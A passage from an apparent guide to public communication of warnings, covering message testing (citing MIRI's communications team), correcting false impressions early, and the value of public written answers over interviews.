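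It is safer to test the message on strangers as well, because writers already know what they meant. They could ask someone to read it and explain it to a friend the next day, then ask the friend what the warning was. Howe, in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, says that MIRI's staff disagreed about how audiences think. Senior staff knew how clever technical people misread the argument, while newer writers had taught difficult ideas to ordinary audiences, and each group doubted the other's approach. The team began testing messages, and Duleba held long conversations with people whose familiarity with the subject varied. Testing cannot stop an opponent from making something up.

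#### Correcting early

A correction may not fully undo a false impression. Aird cites research in which information people first believed kept influencing their reasoning after it was retracted, even when they remembered the retraction well. This is a reason to prevent errors where possible and to correct the rest before many people hear them. 80,000 Hours published its figures on earning to give about two years after the 2013 articles, and people then simplified the correction too. A correction therefore needs a short, accurate sentence that people can repeat in place of the wrong one.

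Public written answers are useful because anyone can compare them with a journalist's version. Habryka, who distrusts interviews, was reasonably happy with how journalists quoted his online comments about the collapse of FTX.

Communicators can have very little time. Coxon began giving interviews on the day of his post, and Forlini's complaint that he had failed to say what people should do appeared within two days.
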